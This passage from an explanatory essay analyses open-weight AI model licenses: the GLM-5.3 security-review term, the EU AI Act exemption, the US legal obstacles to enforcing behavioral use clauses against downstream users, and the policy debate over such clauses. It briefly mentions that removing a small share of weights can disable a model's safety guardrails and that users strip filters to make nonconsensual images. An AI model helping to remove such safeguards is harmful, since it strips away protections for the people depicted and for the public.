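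Many Chinese developers adopted MIT or Apache licenses in 2025 after DeepSeek's switch, but Brand and Lambert found that those with the most capable models were becoming more restrictive. Alibaba released its largest Qwen3.8 model under a custom license. Kimi K3's license requires a commercial agreement from companies that sell access to the model or fine-tune it for customers. MiniMax M3's license requires one above a revenue threshold and also lists prohibited uses.

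The most unusual new term is in the license for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. GLM models up to GLM-5.2 were under the MIT license. The new license adds one condition for any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, which lets others run or fine-tune models on the company's systems. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue of more than $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months, the company must pass Z.ai's security review before using GLM-5.3 for "any commercial purpose". The license, as Brand and Lambert quote it, leaves the scope and method of the review to be "reasonably determined by Z.AI".

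noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the license file, adds that the definition leaves out two kinds of business: products that build the model into specific features, and services that only relay requests to models hosted elsewhere. For nearly everyone else the license works like MIT. Brand and Lambert object that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", while the Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law does define, so a company near the threshold can't be sure whether the condition applies.

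Security may be a real motive, since *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights over cybersecurity risk. But the condition depends on a company's size and line of business, and it doesn't name any harmful conduct. A small firm that used the model to break into computers would never face a review. The condition is closer to Llama's threshold of 700 million users than to anything in the RAIL catalog, and it wouldn't belong in a standard set of behavioral use clauses. Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under plain MIT. By September 2, Flash had almost five times as many downloads as the full model, though its smaller size could easily explain that.

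### The European exemption

European law could give developers another reason to avoid use restrictions, because a license that contains them may not qualify for an open-source exemption. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on those models. As Chae and colleagues explain, Article 53(2) exempts models released under a "free and open-source license" if the developer also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

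Whether a model with a behavioral use clause loses this exemption depends on what the Act means by a free and open-source license. It would lose the exemption under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which rules out such clauses, but a European regulator or court doesn't have to adopt a private organization's definition. Chae and colleagues say that open-weight models may qualify, but they don't address whether an attached use policy changes that, even though their own template has one. The question doesn't affect the largest models, whose developers must provide the documentation under any license. Smaller developers, however, would have to weigh the restrictions they want against extra paperwork.

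## Can the clauses be enforced, and should licenses restrict use at all?

Under US law, a developer would probably struggle to enforce a behavioral use clause against a stranger who downloads an open-weight model and misuses it, but would have a better chance against a company that agreed to the clause directly. The fullest legal analysis is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor. They knew of no model developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms, even when the misuse was obvious. McDuff and colleagues' 2024 position paper covers enforcement in one paragraph.

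Suppose developer A releases an image model under an OpenRAIL. B fine-tunes it and publishes the new version. C downloads B's version and uses it to make sexual images of a real woman without her consent.

Henderson and Lemley read the Stable Diffusion 2 license as prohibiting such images, citing its clauses on harassment, exploiting vulnerable people, and spreading falsehoods to harm others. None of these clauses mentions sexual images. If C never shows the pictures to anyone, C could argue that making them harassed nobody. Even if a court found that the clauses covered C's conduct, the question remains who could sue whom, and for what.

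### Does A own anything to license?

If A has a copyright in the weights, C needs permission to copy them, and C's permission depends on the license. If A has no copyright, C can copy the weights without anyone's permission.

Henderson and Lemley think weights probably have no copyright, for two reasons. First, US copyright requires a human author, and in 2023 the Copyright Office compared prompting an AI model to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, which doesn't make the customer an author. Henderson and Lemley argue that training is similar, because developers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of weights. Second, copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

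The best counterargument is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Someone who downloads a model copies every number in it, much as a software pirate copies a whole program. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights.

A could instead rely on copyright in the software that runs the model, which is probably protected. But C can usually run the weights on different software, and BigScience's use restrictions don't cover the accompanying code. A could also claim the weights as a compilation of the training data, but the United States has no separate database right, and AI companies mostly scraped their data from other people. They would also be reluctant to argue that a model contains its training data, because copyright owners are suing them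 on that theory. Chae and colleagues note that no court has settled the question, so A might still win.

### A condition or a promise

Even with a copyright, A would have to show that the clause is a condition of the license and not a covenant, which is a separate promise. Breaking a condition can infringe the copyright, which binds everyone, while breaking a covenant only breaches the contract, which binds just the people who agreed to it.

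In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court treated the terms of an open-source license as conditions. But in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court required the condition to be connected to the copyright owner's rights, such as the right to copy and distribute. OpenRAIL's duty to pass on the restrictions probably meets this test, since it applies when someone distributes the model. The ban on harassment is a harder case, because the woman's injury comes from the pictures, not from copying the weights.

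### Did B and C agree to anything?

If the copyright claim fails, A needs a contract. US courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user accepts by clicking a button, but are skeptical of "browsewrap" terms, which sit behind a link the user may never open. Meta and Stability AI require anyone who downloads Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official repositories to click to accept the terms. If A did the same, A probably has a contract with B.

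People regularly upload copies of models with the license changed or missing, and Henderson and Lemley found a Hugging Face page where anyone could use a Stability AI model without seeing a link to any terms. Chae and colleagues explain that this is a bigger problem for use restrictions than for ordinary open-source licenses, because a use policy needs the user's consent, or at least adequate notice. Courts treat an open-source license as a one-sided grant of copyright permission, which works without the user's agreement.

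### Does copyright law override the contract?

Contracts fall under state law, and the federal Copyright Act preempts (overrides) state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. It can do so even for material that copyright doesn't protect. Without preemption, a company could use its terms of service to restrict facts and ideas that Congress left free for everyone.

Courts disagree about when federal copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties isn't equivalent to copyright, and many courts follow it. The Second Circuit took a stricter view in 2022, when the lyrics site Genius, which didn't own the lyrics, accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions. The court found that the contract claim was an attempt to control copying. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in California,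 went further in a case about scraping posts from X. He held that X's terms would create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress enacted, though he thought state privacy laws should still apply.

Behavioral use clauses are more likely to survive here than most other terms in AI licenses. A objects to what C did with the model, and a ban on imitating real people protects privacy more than it controls copying. Henderson and Lemley expect that some highly specific clauses of this kind could survive. They are much more doubtful about bans on training competing models, such as the one in the Llama 2 license.

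The pass-on duty may be more vulnerable than the use restrictions. It governs redistribution, which copyright covers, so it is a strong condition if the weights are copyrighted. If they are not, a court that follows the Second Circuit could hold that copyright law preempts the duty.

### Who could sue C?

If B passed the restrictions on to C, as OpenRAIL requires, and C accepted them, B can sue C for breach of contract. But B may be a hobbyist who can't afford a lawyer, and has probably suffered no loss that a court could measure.

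It is unclear whether A can sue C directly. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell considered almost the same case, in which BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and someone uses the company's version to harass him. He couldn't tell whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company would have to. The license requires an enforceable provision but doesn't specify who may enforce it.

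Someone outside a contract can sometimes enforce it if the parties intended it to benefit that person. Mitchell draws a comparison with a lawsuit in which the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, argued that it could enforce the GPL's duty to share source code because it had bought Vizio televisions. The woman in C's images could try a similar argument, but OpenRAIL-M doesn't clearly name her as someone it is meant to benefit.

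*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) cites a more pessimistic view, that B has no duty to enforce the restrictions and A has no right to sue C. If that is correct, the chain of licenses passes the restrictions on to C, but no one has both the right and a reason to enforce them.

Anti-hacking law doesn't provide another way to enforce the clauses. Henderson and Lemley discuss a user who removes a model's filter and then makes intimate images without consent. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), misusing something you may lawfully access doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and this user has lawful access to the whole model.

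| Who sues whom | Claim | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| A sues C | Copyright infringement | The weights may have no copyright, and the clause may be only a promise |
| A sues C | Breach of contract | C made no agreement with A |
| A sues B | Breach of contract, if B dropped the restrictions | Copyright law may override a duty about redistribution |
| B sues C | Breach of contract | C may never have agreed, and B has little reason to sue |
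| The woman sues C | Breach of the license | She has no clear right to enforce it |
| A public authority sues a website that makes such images | State unfair competition law | None that comes from the license |

The last row has a real example from August 2024, when San Francisco's City Attorney sued companies that had modified open models to create nonconsensual intimate images. The suit relied on California's unfair competition law, so it didn't depend on copyright in the weights or on anyone's agreement to a license. Henderson and Lemley point out that the city brought this case, not the developers whose terms the companies had apparently broken.

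### Would anyone notice?

A can't sue over a breach A doesn't know about. When a political group used OpenAI's model to build a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, OpenAI banned the developer's account. But C runs the model on a home computer, so A has no account to ban and no record of what C typed.

In 2025, McDuff and colleagues described tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking". Software that scans code can find a model under a RAIL in someone's project, but it can't show whether the project uses the model to harass people. McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers could use fingerprinting to recognize copies of a model and watermarking to hide a signal in its output. They also want public channels for reporting violations, because academics and small organizations can't monitor use themselves.

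These tools would help more against a company with a public product than against C. A watermark could show that a picture came from A's model, but it wouldn't identify who made the picture. McDuff and colleagues warn that without good tracking, developers may deliberately weaken their models in certain areas. Weakening the model may not stop C either, because anyone with the weights can change them. Henderson and Lemley cite a study in which removing three percent of a model's weights could disable its safety guardrails.

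### Compliance without a lawsuit

The clauses can still affect people who never go to court. Klyman, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper on tracking tools, expects most companies to comply because ignoring a license is a legal risk. Mitchell agrees that a credible threat can work surprisingly well, at least against people who read the terms and have something to lose. Even Henderson and Lemley accept that a company may obey a term that may not be enforceable rather than pay for a long lawsuit it would probably win.

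So the clauses are likely to have the most effect on companies that want to stay out of trouble. Such a company might drop a plan to use A's model for automated decisions about tenants. C has no legal department, and Klyman doubts that use policies change how the average individual behaves. License terms apparently didn't deter the companies San Francisco sued either.

Hosting platforms have more direct power. Chae and colleagues propose that platforms remove, delist or restrict models that people repeatedly misuse, and make users acknowledge safety information before downloading a model. If B's version existed mainly to make sexual images, Hugging Face could take it down under its own rules without proving that A has a copyright. That would make the model harder to find, but it wouldn't remove C's copy. Meta tried to remove unofficial copies of its first Llama model with copyright notices,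 but eventually gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices.

Differences between licenses also make enforcement harder for platforms. Klyman sorted the policies of 30 developers into 127 categories of prohibited use. Amazon's cloud service distributes models from seven of these developers, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the categories. Applying the strictest rule in every category to every model would prohibit uses that many of the developers allow. Standard clauses would let a platform build one set of checks for many models, which is one of the better practical arguments for them.

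### What better wording could fix

Standard wording could fix some of the problems in the A, B and C case, most clearly vagueness. The license generator's mandatory clause on imitation forbids using a model to synthesize or modify a real person's appearance without that person's "prior informed consent". Under it, C would be in breach as soon as C made the pictures, whether or not anyone else saw them. A specific clause is also less likely to be preempted.

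The license's wording could also settle who may enforce it. Mitchell suggests requiring users to "agree to" the restrictions rather than "comply with" them, because lawyers more readily associate "agree to" with a contract. A stronger license could also require B to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations, and let A and people harmed by misuse enforce them too. But B would then have to police strangers, and many hobbyists would probably rather start from an Apache-licensed model.

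Poor notice results partly from how licenses are drafted and partly from how people distribute models. A short standard license that people recognize would help, and platforms could require users to click through the license before every download, including downloads of modified versions.

No wording can create a copyright that the law doesn't recognize, bind C if someone has removed the license from C's copy, or let A find out what C is doing at home. Standardization would therefore help most with claims against people who knowingly accepted the terms, and least with claims against anonymous users at the end of the chain.

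### Should developers make these rules?

Some critics would object to the clauses even if courts enforced them perfectly. The free software movement defines free software by four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, study how it works, redistribute it, and distribute modified versions. McDuff and colleagues accept that behavioral use clauses contradict these freedoms. They report that the Open Source Initiative began defining open source AI partly in response to licenses with such clauses, and its definition keeps the same principles.

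The practical argument for unrestricted use is that developers can't foresee every good use of a model, so a broad ban will block some of them. Henderson and Lemley argue that blanket bans on AI for medical diagnosis could be socially harmful if they became widespread. They also worry about the effect of restrictions on safety research. The policy for Llama 3.2 prohibits users from circumventing the model's safety measures and makes no exception for researchers who want to test them. A university's lawyers may take that term seriously even if people with bad intentions ignore it.

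Developers also have their own reasons for choosing what to ban. Klyman found that 26 of the 30 policies explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, while only 21 explicitly prohibited child sexual abuse material or other harm to children. The other nine don't permit child abuse images, since every policy bans illegal content. Klyman suggests that some companies may be responding more to political and reputational risk than to the severity of the harm. Baidu and DeepSeek, following Chinese regulatory guidance, prohibit content that subverts state power or undermines national unity, which shows that the kind of license term used to restrict deepfakes can also restrict political dissent.

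Henderson and Lemley see this as a reason to prefer statutes. Legislatures, unlike companies, answer to voters, and companies are more likely to enforce terms that protect their business than terms that protect the public. A statute also works better in the case of A, B and C because it applies to C whether or not C agreed to anything, and a prosecutor or the woman herself may be able to use it without A's help.

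They recognize that private rules can sometimes go further than the law. The First Amendment prevents US governments from banning some hate speech and disinformation, but a developer could forbid them by contract. Whether this is an advantage depends on how much one trusts developers to decide what people may say. Policymakers may also rely on clauses that don't work. When a US agency asked in 2024 about the effects of open models on people's rights and safety, Meta pointed to the Llama 2 use policy as one of its protections.

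McDuff and colleagues, who support RAILs, reply that the clauses are an option for developers, not something every license should have. They use the name RAIL to distinguish these licenses from open source. Contractor and colleagues had earlier argued that licenses could help where legislation was slow. Making the clauses optional is a fair answer to the complaint that they threaten open source, particularly since most popular open-weight models have permissive licenses. It is less convincing for downstream users, who have to accept the clauses a developer chooses or find another model.

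The regulatory gap is also a better argument for some clauses than for others. A legislature can ban sexual images made without consent, and the ban will probably work better than A's license. It is much less likely to pass a law about one model's technical limits, such as the weather model's poor forecasts outside its region. For those limits, though, a clear warning in the documentation might do nearly as much good as a license term.

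California has combined the two approaches by requiring certain license terms in a statute. Its AI Transparency Act, as Henderson and Lemley quoted it in 2025, requires covered AI providers to add hidden labels that identify machine-generated content. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to keep the labeling function. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled that function, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

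Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much for open-weight models, because they expect no one to enforce the license term. They may be too pessimistic about B, since the duty to stop using the system comes from the statute and doesn't depend on A having a copyright. But A has to discover the change first, and C may already have a copy. The act also requires only a label, so C wouldn't break this rule by making the same images with the label intact.
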